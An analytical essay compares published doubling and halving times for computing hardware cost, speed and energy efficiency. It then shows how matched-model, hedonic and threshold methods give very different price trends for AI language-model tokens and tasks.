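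Moore also points out that his chart of transistors shipped has no bumps, while the chart of revenue does. Since the average price is revenue divided by shipments, the bumps must be in the price. The industry kept increasing its output through booms and recessions, and prices adjusted. A constant rate therefore describes the number of transistors made better than it describes their price, at least from one year to the next.

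### Exponential growth, a constant rate and a common rate

The exchange treats three separate claims as one: that computing grew exponentially, that it grew at a constant rate, and that the same rate fits every metric.

The claim of exponential growth holds if it means that computing repeatedly improved by large multiples, rather than by similar amounts each year. By Tuomi's own numbers, if Intel's processors had gained the same number of transistors every year from 1971 to 2000, they would have gained about 1.4 million a year. The 1972 processor would then have had as many as the 80486 SL, which Intel launched 20 years later.

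Tuomi means something stricter by exponential growth. He compares it to money in a bank account at a fixed interest rate, where growth depends only on the current balance. In his view, the chip industry didn't grow this way because outside events kept changing its speed. He says it hit a limit several times and escaped thanks to a new market, such as calculators, the IBM PC or the internet. I find no reason in Kurzweil's figures to doubt this history, but it is an argument against a self-contained process with a fixed rate and doesn't count against repeated multiplication.

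Almost none of the series that Moore and Kurzweil cite grew at a constant rate. Kurzweil's own law says that the rate rises, but not all of the series sped up. Moore (2003), in *No exponential is forever*, wrote only that many of the industry's parameters had changed "approximately exponentially". Chip makers had been introducing a new manufacturing process about every three years, each of which doubled the density of components. Moore recalls that once they recognised this pattern, they moved to a two-year cycle to get ahead of their competitors. Growth in the size of wafers, the silicon discs that makers cut into chips, slowed instead. At their early growth rate, wafers would have been 57 inches across by 2000, but they reached about 12.

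Over longer periods the breaks are larger. Nordhaus estimates that computer performance has improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since people calculated by hand, with a major break in the trend around the Second World War. Averaged over the century and a half he studies, performance doubled every 3.3 to 3.7 years. The 45-fold uncertainty in the total improvement hardly affects this average, but the average doesn't show the break in the trend.

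The yearly rate of improvement may also vary with how much the industry produces. Semiconductor Digest's *Using learning curve theory to redefine Moore's Law* (2003) proposes restating the law as a learning curve, in which cost falls as an industry's cumulative output grows. In that case, the price would take longer to halve if production slowed, even if each doubling of cumulative output still cut cost by the same percentage.

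Neither side supports the claim that one rate fits all metrics, since Kurzweil's reply depends on its being false and Tuomi's evidence refutes it. Tuomi's complaint about loose definitions is strongest here. A defender of an 18-month doubling can cite memory prices in the early 1980s, microprocessor prices up to 1996 or desktop prices in the early 1990s, all of which come within two months of it. A critic can cite mainframes, or memory prices after 1985. If supporters can choose the metric afterwards, the law can't fail, and Semiconductor Digest likewise warned that Moore's law was in danger of losing its meaning. But the complaint doesn't apply to claims that specify the metric, such as "the average price of a transistor halved every 1.6 years between 1968 and 2004", which anyone can check.

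The growth rate matters more to Kurzweil's forecasts than the label "exponential". In *The Pessimist*, the economist Arnold Kling concluded from Tuomi's article that the true doubling time might be closer to three years, and noted that this would affect Kurzweil's long-range predictions. Over 30 years, doubling every 18 months produces about a thousand times more growth than doubling every three years, so Kurzweil can be right that growth is exponential and still be wrong by that factor about future computing power.

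## How fast does computing hardware improve, and by which measure?

Researchers have published many more growth rates for computing since Tuomi and Kurzweil's exchange. Recent estimates of hardware's doubling time range from nine months to more than 20 years, mostly because the researchers measured different things.

The cost of computation has the longest record. Nordhaus's series starts with calculation by hand, and *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) continues it to 2022. The paper covers ordinary processors (CPUs) and graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once and are now the main hardware for AI. The research institute Epoch AI estimates the speed per dollar of AI chips.

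Other researchers study whole machines. *Green HPC* (Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues, 2024) analysed the Top500, a twice-yearly ranking of the most powerful supercomputers, and its companion for energy efficiency, the Green500. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) collected data on about 500 supercomputers built from AI chips. The energy researcher Koomey is known for a rule of thumb about computations per unit of energy. Blok's *Trends in Computing (2011)* tracked the prices of computer parts in local shops.

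The table converts their rates into doubling times. "History" marks series that end before 2025.

| What doubles | Sample | Period | Months to double | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar | Computers of each era | 1990–2010 | 18 | Nordhaus | History |
| CPU performance per dollar | Mostly server processors | 2000–2005 | 19 | Coyle and Hampton | History |
| Same | Same | 2005–2015 | 40 | Coyle and Hampton | History |
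| Same | Same | 2015–2022 | 257 | Coyle and Hampton | History |
| GPU speed per dollar, 32-bit | 470 GPUs | 2006–2021 | 30 | Epoch AI | History |
| AI chip speed per dollar | 24 chips, weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | 21 | Epoch AI | Current |
| Memory per dollar | Parts in Canadian shops | To January 2021 | 53 | Blok | History |
| Computations per unit of energy | Computers in general | Rule of thumb | 18 | Koomey | History |
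| Speed per watt | Most efficient Green500 machine | 2013–2023 | 31 | Benhari and colleagues | History |
| Speed per watt, 16-bit | Top ten AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 28 | Pilz and colleagues | Current |
| Speed, 64-bit | Top500 | 1993–2023 | 22 | Benhari and colleagues | History |
| Speed, 16-bit | Top ten AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 9 | Pilz and colleagues | Current |
| Power needed | Same | 2019–2025 | 12–13 | Pilz and colleagues | Current |
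| Hardware cost | Same | 2019–2025 | 13 | Pilz and colleagues | Current |
| Total speed of AI chips sold per quarter | All AI chips | Since 2024 | 9 | Epoch AI | Current |

### The cost of a computation

Nordhaus measured speed in standardised operations per second and converted each machine's price into an hourly cost. As Coyle and Hampton describe his method, he assumed 10% real interest, 10% depreciation and 2,000 hours of use a year. A $10,000 computer would cost $2,000 a year, or $1 an hour. Because he kept these assumptions fixed, they affect the hourly cost but not its halving time.

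Coyle and Hampton put the fall in his series at four orders of magnitude between 1990 and 2010, which is a halving every 18 months. (Nordhaus published in 2007, so the last years must come from later data or a loose reading of the dates.)

For the years after 2000, Coyle and Hampton matched CPU prices with scores on the SPEC benchmarks, a set of tests based on real programs. They fitted a trend whose slope could change in 2005, soon after clock speeds had stalled, and again in 2015. The doubling time for performance per dollar was 19 months before 2005, 40 months from 2005 to 2015, and 21 years after 2015.

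Their table lists the decline in cost for 2000–2005 as 19.5% a year, but they used base-10 logarithms, so the figure means 0.195 orders of magnitude a year. That is a yearly fall of 36%, or a halving every 19 months. Misreading the figure as an ordinary percentage would give a halving every 38 months. Their total confirms the logarithmic reading, because the yearly rates add up to the fall of almost exactly two orders of magnitude they report for 2000 to 2022.

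The 21-year halving time for computing costs after 2015 is an average over four benchmarks with different trends. The cost of running many whole-number tasks at once halved every six years, and the cost of running many decimal tasks at once halved every seven. For one whole-number task at a time, the decline in cost was too small to distinguish from zero, and for one decimal task at a time the cost rose, doubling in about five years. Only the benchmarks that run many tasks at once gain much from the extra processors on newer chips.

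GPUs improved faster. Coyle and Hampton used the same GPU data as Epoch AI and found that speed per dollar doubled every 25 months until 2015 and every 44 months after that. Epoch AI fitted a single trend to all the years and found a doubling time of 30 months.

To combine the two kinds of chip in one cost index, Coyle and Hampton needed to know how much computing people do on GPUs. Nobody had measured that, so they tried three assumptions about the GPU share in 2022. If it reached 5%, the combined cost halved every 16 years after 2015. If it reached 45%, in line with the Top500, the cost halved every five years. If it reached 50%, the cost halved every 3.6 years, slightly faster than the cost of GPU computing alone, probably because the index also reflects users moving from the more expensive kind of computing to the cheaper one.

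The same kind of shift drives the current figure from Epoch AI, which divides the combined speed of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by the money spent on them. From 2023 to mid-2024, speed per dollar grew only 6% a year, and at that rate it would take 12 years to double. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The fitted average doubling time is 21 months, with a 90% confidence interval of about 17 to 28 months. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives 25 months.

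The 30-month and 21-month figures don't establish that progress has sped up, because Epoch AI changed the metric and the weighting between the two studies, and the new series contains only one big change of generation. A longer comparison does support the faster rate for Nvidia's data-centre chips. Epoch AI estimates that the GB300 of 2025 is about 200 times as fast as the P100 of 2016 and costs 5.5 times as much. That makes it 37 times as cost-effective, which means cost-effectiveness doubled about every 21 months.

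### Number formats and peak speed

A chip does more calculations per second when the numbers are shorter. AI developers mostly used 32-bit numbers until the 2010s, moved to 16-bit in the late 2010s and are now moving to 8-bit. Epoch AI finds that the 16-bit speed of AI chips doubles about every 27 months. If developers also halved the length of their numbers twice in ten years, and each halving doubled the speed, the speed they get would double about every 19 months. Numbers can't keep getting shorter indefinitely, so a trend that includes these gains is likely to slow.

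Estimates differ on how much the number format affects the doubling time of GPU speed per dollar. In a 2019 analysis cited by Epoch AI, Bergal found that speed per dollar doubled every 4.4 years in 32-bit, every 3.0 years in 16-bit, and every 1.8 years when the chip could also combine a multiplication and an addition in one step. Epoch AI suspects that the last figure is due to the small sample of nine data points. Its own data on 91 GPUs give a doubling time of 2.3 years in 16-bit, which isn't significantly different from its 2.5 years in 32-bit.

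Epoch AI's current series mostly avoids the problem by multiplying operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits. A chip that does twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones gets the same score in either format. This makes chips comparable, but it leaves out the speed a user gains by switching to shorter numbers. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit speed and includes a warning that AI training may run faster than the chart shows, because it can use shorter numbers.

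These figures are also peak speeds from chip makers' specifications. Supercomputers on the Top500 have to run Linpack, a program that solves a large set of equations. According to Benhari and colleagues, the top machine of 2023 reached 71% of its peak, and the top machine's share has declined over time. This decline has a modest effect on growth rates. If the share fell from 90% to 71% in ten years while peak speed doubled every 24 months, the speed achieved would double every 26 months.

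The doubling time can depend heavily on the type of job. Between 2018 and 2022, the Linpack speed of the top machine grew 7.7-fold, doubling every 16 months. On a test that searches large networks of linked data, the best result grew only 3.3-fold, doubling every 28 months. The speed of that search is limited more by moving data than by arithmetic.

Achieved performance can also grow faster than peak speed. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that capacity for agentic inference, or running AI models on tasks with many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the 8-bit computing capacity of the same chips grew 2.6-fold.

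Peak speed per dollar can rank two chips in the wrong order for some jobs. Nvidia's H20 has about a seventh of the H100's peak speed, but Pilz and colleagues note that it runs some AI models about as fast because it can read its memory quickly. In Epoch AI's data, the H20 delivers about a third as much peak speed per dollar, so its price must be a little under half the H100's. It is therefore about twice as good value for running those models.

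### Purchase prices, rents and whole systems

Most price series use each chip's launch price. Epoch AI does the same for nearly every chip, but it lowers the price of the H100 from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Adjusted for inflation, the H100's speed per dollar rose by a quarter over those years, which a series of launch prices would not show.

The price also depends on who is buying. Google and Amazon design AI chips for their own use, and Epoch AI prices these chips at what the companies pay to have them made. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e delivers 2.5 times as much speed per dollar as the GB300, whose price includes Nvidia's margin. Outside buyers would probably pay more for the Google chip. If more spending went to in-house chips, average speed per dollar would rise even if no chip got better.

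Rents can change at a different rate from hardware prices because they also cover electricity, buildings and the owner's profit. Coyle and Hampton tracked the price of two popular types of Amazon cloud server from 2010 to 2022, adjusting for the speed of the hardware. The price fell fastest around late 2013, when a competitor entered the UK market, and more slowly from the mid-2010s on. Someone who rents AI chips can't assume the price will fall at the rate Epoch AI estimates.

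When an owner hasn't published a system's cost, Pilz and colleagues estimate it from the price of the chips. They multiply that price by 1.64 to include the rest of the server and by 1.23 to include the network, then take off 15% for a bulk discount, which gives about 1.7 times the price of the chips. They use the same factors for every year, so they would miss a trend in the cost of networks. They expect a typical estimate to be within a factor of three of the true cost.

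A discount on the older of two machines can make progress look much slower than it was. Summit, the leading AI supercomputer in 2019, cost about $200 million, and xAI's Colossus, the leader in 2025, cost an estimated $7 billion. By these figures, speed per dollar rose only 1.6-fold in six years, while the fitted trends for speed and cost imply more than a fivefold rise. Part of the gap arises because Summit's buyer, a US national laboratory, reportedly got its GPUs at close to half price.

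### The largest machine and the rest of the list

Benhari and colleagues report that performance on the Top500 doubled every 1.87 years (about 22 months) on average, with a clear slowdown from the second half of 2013. They plot both the top machine and the average of the list, but don't make clear which one this doubling time describes. Pilz and colleagues take it to be the top machine. However, Benhari and colleagues also list how much each group improved from 2010 to 2022, which implies that the top machine's speed doubled every 16 months and the whole list's every 21 months, so the 1.87-year figure fits the whole list better.

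For the whole list, the doubling time lengthened from 17 months in 2010–2014 to 22 in 2014–2018 and 27 in 2018–2022. Over the same periods, the top machine's doubling time rose from 13 months to 23, then fell to 16 as owners of the largest machines adopted GPUs and similar chips. Some of the slowdown may come from machines missing from the list, since owners choose whether to report, large companies often don't, and China stopped submitting machines in 2022.

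AI supercomputers have grown faster. Pilz and colleagues fit a trend to 57 machines that were among the ten fastest when they started operating, and find that their speed grew 2.5-fold a year, or doubled every nine months. The number of chips and the speed per chip each grew about 1.6-fold a year. Company-owned machines doubled in speed every eight months and public ones every 13.

The record speed in Pilz and colleagues' data grew more slowly than this trend. Colossus in March 2025 was 57 times as fast as Summit in January 2019, which is a doubling every 13 months. In June 2024, the record was only seven times Summit's speed, a doubling every 23 months, so Colossus alone cut the record's doubling time by almost half. Pilz and colleagues found several machines from 2017 and 2018 well above their later trend, and they doubt that their sample from those years is complete. Their narrow confidence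 interval, growth of 2.4 to 2.7 times a year, doesn't account for machines that may be missing.

Epoch AI also gives a doubling time of nine months for the total speed of AI chips sold per quarter. That figure covers the whole market, while the matching trend for AI supercomputers covers the largest machines, so neither confirms the other. Much of the growth in both comes from higher spending. In Epoch AI's price data, spending on AI chips rose from $22 billion in the first quarter of 2024 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, which accounts for about half of the growth in speed sold over that time.

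### Energy

Under Koomey's rule, computations per unit of energy double about every 18 months. Benhari and colleagues compared the rule with the efficiency of the top machine on the Green500, which rose from 4.5 billion operations per second per watt in late 2013 to 65 billion in 2023. That is a 14-fold gain, or a doubling every 31 months, whereas Koomey's rule would have given a 100-fold gain. Efficiency lagged the rule's pace most in the early years, then improved at nearly that pace as more builders combined CPUs with GPUs. Such machines are about ten times as efficient as those with CPUs alone.

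Newer figures for AI hardware are similar. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years for leading chips. For whole AI supercomputers, including cooling and power conversion, Pilz and colleagues find 28 months, with nearly all of the gain coming from the chips. They estimate that an AI data centre drew 1.22 times as much power as its computers in 2019 and 1.10 times in 2025. The ratio can't go below 1, so better cooling can add little more.

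### One method, several parts

The figures so far come from researchers with different methods, which is one source of disagreement. Blok avoided it by applying a single method to every part of a typical home computer. He recorded monthly prices from Canadian shop advertisements and fitted each series by regression, giving recent data the most weight. He wrote most of the page by 2011 but kept updating the numbers, so most of the results describe the few years before January 2021.

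| Quantity per Canadian dollar | Doubling time (months) | Growth rate g per year |
|---|---|---|
| Processor and motherboard speed | 1,564 ± 5,180 | 0.005 ± 0.018 |
| Memory | 53 ± 19 | 0.157 ± 0.056 |
| Hard disk capacity | −85 ± 34 | −0.098 ± 0.039 |
| Internet speed per monthly fee | 56 ± 14 | 0.149 ± 0.037 |
| Dial-up modem speed (ended earlier) | 200 ± 77 | 0.042 ± 0.016 |

The growth rates are easier to interpret than the doubling times. The doubling time for processor speed per dollar has an error of 5,180 months because that measure barely changed. Memory grew faster than processor speed per dollar by about two and a half standard errors, so the difference is probably real. The growth rates of memory and internet speed can't be distinguished. One standard error either way gives a lopsided range of 39 to 83 months for memory's doubling time.

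Blok's notes suggest that much of the variation came from markets. Memory prices hardly moved until late 1995, when he believes a monopoly ended. They jumped around 2001, apparently because of price fixing. Disk capacity per dollar grew exponentially until 2011, when floods in Thailand cut production.

Blok gets his overall doubling time of 511 months by averaging the doubling times for the motherboard, memory and hard disk, one of which is negative. Averaging the growth rates instead gives 2.1% a year, or a doubling in about 387 months. If the motherboard's growth rate had been −0.005 instead of 0.005, the average growth rate would still have been 1.8%, but Blok's method would have given −532 months, which would imply that computers were getting worse.

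### Choosing a series

Someone who wants to buy a fixed amount of computation later needs a trend in price-performance, which Epoch AI estimates doubles every 21 months for AI chips. At that rate, a job that needs $1 million of chips today would need about $300,000 in three years, or between $230,000 and $410,000 across the estimate's confidence interval. These figures exclude electricity, and the saving may come in a jump when a new generation of chips arrives. For software that runs on CPUs and can't be divided among many processors, the latest evidence shows almost no saving. For rented computers, the relevant trend is the rental price.

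A planner choosing a site for a data centre needs to know its peak power demand. If the amount of computing is fixed, the 28-month trend in efficiency means that the power needed falls by about a quarter for each year the hardware purchase is delayed. If the site is for one of the largest AI machines, demand doubles every 12 or 13 months because owners use the gains in efficiency to build bigger machines. Colossus needed about 300 megawatts in March 2025, and Epoch AI (2026) describes the largest AI data centres as approaching a gigawatt, which is close to that trend. By June 2030, the largest machine would need 11 gigawatts if demand doubled every 12 months, or about 9, the figure Pilz and colleagues publish, if it doubled every 13. They doubt that a single site could get that much power and expect companies to spread their training across several sites.

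If the speed of the largest machine keeps doubling every nine months, a machine 100 times as fast as Colossus would exist by June 2030 and cost about $200 billion. Owners reached that rate by nearly doubling their spending each year, and to sustain it they would have to keep doubling both their spending and their power supply about once a year. If budgets stopped growing, speed would grow only as fast as speed per dollar, which doubled every 30 months in the same data. If power supply stopped growing first, speed would double every 28 months, in line with energy efficiency.

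## How does the way quality is held constant change a price trend?

Dividing a chip's price by its speed works because speed serves as a measure of the chip's quality. Most products have no single measure of quality. If a new product costs as much as the one it replaces and does more, the price of a given quality has fallen, but how far it has fallen depends on how researchers account for the improvement. They mainly use three methods, which can give very different halving times for the same prices.

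### Three rates from one set of prices

Suppose products A and B are on sale in the first year and C joins them in the second. A test gives each product a quality score.

| Product | Quality score | Price in year 1 | Price in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | $10 | $9 |
| B | 2 | $20 | $18 |
| C | 4 | – | $12 |

A matched-model index follows the price of each individual product. A and B both became 10% cheaper, so the index falls 10%, a rate that halves prices every 6.6 years. C has no effect because it has no price in year 1. It joins the index in year 3, when its price is compared with its year 2 price, so the index never includes the improvement that C brought at launch.

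A hedonic index adjusts for quality by regressing price on it. The geometric mean price fell from $14.14 to $12.48, while average quality rose by half a doubling. In a regression on all five prices, each doubling of quality adds 29% to the price, so half a doubling should have raised the average price by about 14%, to $16.05. The actual average was 22% below that, which means the price at constant quality halves every 33 months.

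The threshold method tracks the price of the cheapest product that reaches a fixed level of quality. The cheapest product scoring at least 2 was B at $20 in the first year and C at $12 in the second, a fall of 40%, or a halving every 16 months. The cheapest product scoring at least 1 was A in both years, and its price fell only 10%.

The hedonic index falls less than the price at a threshold of 2 because A and B are still on sale near their old prices and count as much as C. But few people would buy B for $18 when C is better and costs $12. Without B in year 2, the hedonic index falls 35%.

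All three methods give the same rate if sellers reprice their old products in line with the new one. If A had dropped to $3 and B to $6, matching C, each method would have shown a 70% fall. The methods give different rates here because the old prices barely changed.

### Microprocessors with fixed list prices

*How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2018) compares the official US producer price index for microprocessors, which used matched models, with a hedonic index that measured quality by benchmark scores. According to Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), the 2018 paper found that the official index understated the price decline once the list prices of existing chips stopped changing.

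A matched-model index picks up much of the improvement in chips indirectly, as long as makers cut the prices of their old chips when better ones arrive. When a maker stops doing this, the index flattens even if new chips are improving as fast as before, and a forecaster could mistake the change in pricing for a slowdown in technology. Kurzweil distrusted hedonic prices, but a matched-model index would have shown even slower progress.

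### AI services, priced by the token

The same thing now happens with AI language models, according to Zhu. These models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or chunks of a few letters, and companies charge by the million tokens. Better models usually arrive as new products at prices close to those of the models they surpass, and the prices of existing models change little.

Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models, mostly from archived web pages, and estimated a capability score for 782 models from 4,605 benchmark results. About 500 models have both a price and a score. The score adjusts for benchmark difficulty, so a model isn't penalized for taking only hard tests. Ten benchmarks with results for both older and newer models link the generations to a single scale. Zhu then regressed the logarithm of price on capability in overlapping 13-month windows, with a separate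 effect for each month. Using separate windows let the estimated price of capability change over time.

In the November 2026 revision, the matched-model index falls at a rate of 0.07 a year from January 2025 to July 2026, a halving time of about ten years. The hedonic index falls at 0.51 a year, a halving time of 16 months. The 95% interval for the hedonic rate is 0.11 to 0.89, which corresponds to halving times from more than six years down to nine months.

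The calculation works as it did for A, B and C. The average posted price of the models on sale rose at a rate of 0.07 a year. Their average capability also rose, which at the going price of capability would have raised the price at a rate of 0.58 a year. Subtracting 0.58 from 0.07 gives the 0.51 fall. February and September 2025 account for half of the total fall. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano first entered the panel in those months, while the models already on sale barely moved the index. From January to July 2026 the hedonic index didn't fall.

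Zhu's hedonic rate also depends on how the regression treats errors in the capability scores. Random errors in a measure of quality usually make the relation between price and quality look flatter than it is. The estimated value of improvement is then too low, and the index falls more slowly. Zhu tried three treatments, running each with all ten linking benchmarks and again without six that looked suspect.

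| Treatment of the capability scores | Rate and halving time, all ten benchmarks | Rate and halving time, without the six |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws from the plausible range (chosen in advance) | 0.51, 16 months | 0.34, 24 months |
| Uncertain scores pulled towards the average of models that entered at the same time | 0.75, 11 months | 0.35, 24 months |
| Scores taken as exact | 0.89, 9 months | 0.38, 22 months |

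Zhu doesn't know which treatment is right, but notes that the random draws ignore price information and so bias the rate downwards.

Models from different release years scored differently on the six suspect benchmarks, beyond what their capability would explain. This could happen if developers had trained newer models on the test questions, though Zhu can't prove it. Dropping the six leaves the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.998. But a hedonic index also depends on how much better one model is than another, which a ranking doesn't show. If the scores are treated as exact, dropping the six cuts the estimated price of a given gain in capability by about half, and the rate falls from 0.89 to 0.38. Only one of the three rates without them is clearly different from zero.

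In all six combinations, the central estimate of the hedonic rate is 4.7 to 12.3 times the matched-model rate. The evidence that matched models understate the fall in prices is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular halving time.

### The cheapest model that passes a test

Epoch AI used the threshold method on token prices. For each of six benchmarks, it took the scores of models that had set a record, listed the cheapest model to reach each score over time, and fitted a trend to the prices. The price fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and score, which means it halved every four months to every five weeks or so. The median factor was 50, or 200 when Epoch AI used only models released since January 2024.

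A small change in the quality threshold can greatly change the estimated price trend. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* repeats a figure from Stanford's AI Index: the price of performance at the level of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, or by a factor of about 21 a year. Epoch AI's data contain the same two prices, and GPT-3.5's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, is 64.8%. In March 2023, about three months after GPT-3.5, OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 68% and cost $2. Starting the series with that model and ending with the same $0.07 model gives a factor of about 8 a year. Raising the threshold by about three points more than halves the yearly factor because the series then starts after the first big price cut.

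The estimate of a 900-fold price fall per year is weaker still. It is for models that match the 53% GPT-4o scored on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science. The trend is fitted to four models released within seven months of 2024, over which the price fell from $7.50 to $0.12, so nobody has observed a 900-fold fall in a year at that level. The $0.12 model, Phi 4, scored exactly 53%, and Epoch AI puts the standard error of its own scores on this test at around three points. If Phi 4 is left out and the series continues with the later DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored 57% and 62%, the same kind of fit gives a factor of about 150 a year, which is still very fast but shows that most of the 900 depends on one borderline score.

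The threshold method selects the cheapest model that passes a test, so it tends to pick models that got a lucky score or that their developers had tuned to the test. A hedonic index is less exposed to this problem because it averages over many models.

### The price of a completed task

A buyer usually cares about the price of an answer, which depends on both the token price and the number of tokens used. Suppose one model costs $1 per million tokens and uses 10,000 tokens on a question, while another costs $4 per million and uses 1,000. The first costs 1 cent per question and the second 0.4 cents, despite its higher token price. Differences in token use became important with reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Epoch AI excluded these models from its token-price trends for this reason.

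Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated the cost of running a whole benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by their price. They regressed this cost on the benchmark score and the date, for April 2024 to November 2025. Their main results leave out any model that cost more and scored lower than an earlier one, just as the example above left out B.

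| Benchmark | Yearly factor, without outclassed models | 90% interval | Yearly factor, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 | 2.4–11.5 | 3.8 |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7 | 5.3–25.9 | 7.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7 | 0.7–32.2 | 1.6 |

Their summary of "5 to 10 times a year" means that the price halves about every four to five months. For software, the interval is so wide that the price might not have fallen at all. Including every model makes the estimated fall slower on all three benchmarks.

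Gundlach and colleagues also examined models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, because competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. For these models, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year. The researchers assumed that hardware costs fell 30% a year, so they multiplied 4.6 by 0.7 and attributed the remaining factor of about 3 to better algorithms. But according to the title of the study they cite, performance per dollar improves 30% a year, so costs fall by 23% and the remaining factor is 3.5.

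Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI reported the fastest recent average price decline in *The Plunging Price of Thought* (2026). For each level of performance on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and game skills, they found the cheapest model able to reach it at each date and counted all the tokens it used, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*. The cost of reaching a given level has fallen 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year, so it halves about every three months.

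The rate at which costs fall varies with the type of task. Costs fell by 39–43% a quarter for games (7-fold to 9-fold a year) and by 50–52% for mathematics (16-fold to 19-fold). The rate varies even more with how long ago a model first reached the given level of performance. On average, the cost falls 66% a quarter just after a model reaches the level, which would be about 75-fold a year, and 32% a quarter two years later, or less than 5-fold a year. Emberson and Roodman suggest that the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until competitors arrive, but they didn't test this.

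Zhu also calculated a hedonic index per completed task, but it doesn't establish a decline. The price rises at 0.31 a year in one version of the index, rises at 0.79 in another and falls at 0.48 in the third, and all three intervals include zero. This is not evidence against Emberson and Roodman, because Zhu had only one measurement of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026, and applied it to all earlier months. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that were cheapest for some level of performance in Emberson and Roodman's data.

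### Why the estimates are so far apart

| Estimate | Method | Unit | Period | Yearly factor | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | Matched-model | Token | January 2025 – July 2026 | 1.07 | 10 years |
| Zhu | Hedonic | Token | Same | 1.7 | 16 months |
| Zhu | Threshold, two levels | Token | Same | 1.6 and 2.3 | 18 and 10 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Regression without outclassed models | Benchmark run | April 2024 – November 2025 | 5–12 | 3–5 months |
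| Epoch AI | Threshold | Token | November 2021 – February 2025 | 9–900 | 1–4 months |
| Emberson and Roodman | Threshold | Task | Since 2023 | 13 | 3 months |

The choice of method explains the differences among Zhu's estimates, but not the gap between Zhu's estimates and the others. Zhu also tracked the price of the cheapest model above a capability threshold, set once at the January 2025 median and once at the 75th percentile. Even the price that fell faster dropped only 2.3-fold a year.

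Part of the remaining gap exists because the estimates cover different periods. Epoch AI's fastest trends all start after January 2024, and its data end in February 2025, when Zhu's window had barely begun. The 13-fold average includes 2024, while Zhu's window includes seven months of 2026 in which prices did not fall. Gundlach and colleagues think their rates are lower than Epoch AI's partly because their data miss the market's early years, when prices fell unusually fast. But Epoch AI found that prices fell faster after January 2024 than before.

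The price trend also depends on the level of performance held constant. Gundlach and colleagues split models by their GPQA Diamond score and found that prices fell 31-fold per year in the top band and 1.7-fold per year in the lowest. Many models had already passed Zhu's two thresholds by January 2025, while most of Epoch AI's thresholds start with a model that had just set a record. Emberson and Roodman's results suggest that prices should fall fastest when a trend starts at a new record.

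Measuring price per task instead of per token can make the estimated decline faster or slower. Reasoning models use more tokens, so the cost per task falls more slowly than the price per token. Epoch AI checked six of its trends for this effect, and in the most extreme case the price per token fell 400-fold a year while the cost of the evaluation fell 200-fold. But reasoning also lets small, cheap models reach scores that used to require large ones, and token-price studies that exclude reasoning models leave out this saving, which task-based studies include.

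The sample may matter as much as the method. For 56 models with usage data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, Zhu's hedonic price fell 7-fold in 2025, or about 22-fold with each model weighted by the tokens it processed. The matched-model price of the same 56 models rose. Depending on the sample, a hedonic index can therefore fall as fast as a threshold series.

These choices also affect comparisons with other technologies. Epoch AI announced Emberson and Roodman's result under the headline "AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology". Pplware lists the rates they compared it with, including a yearly factor of 1.84 for DNA sequencing and 1.51 for computing from 1940 to 2001. These are growth rates of 0.61 and 0.41, compared with 2.56 for a 13-fold fall. But Zhu's chosen hedonic rate for AI is 0.51, which is slower than the rate for DNA sequencing. Emberson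 and Roodman acknowledge that they compare a changing mixture of AI services with market prices of more uniform products. Tom's Hardware also reports in *The price of AI is crashing* that their AI series is extrapolated before 2023.

### Averages across market segments

The average rate of price change for the whole market also depends on how much weight each segment gets. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) fitted a separate trend to each of three price tiers. Prices halved every 1.10 years for models under $0.50 per million input tokens and every 1.55 years for those between $0.50 and $5. For models above $5, the fitted halving time is 3.59 years, but the trend explains only 3% of the variation in price.

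These rates don't show how the price of a fixed quality changes, because Du compares whichever models are in a tier at each date. A model that becomes cheap enough leaves its tier, which hides some of the price decline. The tier boundaries are also unclear, since Du lists GPT-4 as a top-tier model but starts the middle tier's price history with it.

The price trend depends on how much weight each tier gets. Taking Du's rates as given, a buyer who spends 80% of their budget on the most expensive tier and 20% on the cheapest would see prices halve about every 30 months. With the shares reversed, prices would halve every 15 months, and an unweighted average of the tiers would match neither buyer's trend.

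### Which rate to use

A company that has built a product around one model and can't easily replace it should plan with the matched-model rate and budget for almost no fall in price. This could change if sellers start cutting the prices of existing models. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their prices within six weeks in the summer of 2026.

A statistical agency that wants to separate growth in AI use from changes in price needs a hedonic index, ideally weighted by spending. Zhu had no spending data for the whole period and could see only list prices, so discounts to large customers might have made actual prices fall faster or slower than list prices. The choice of index matters in practice because, as Zhu notes, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics tracks consumer software prices with matched models and no hedonic adjustment.

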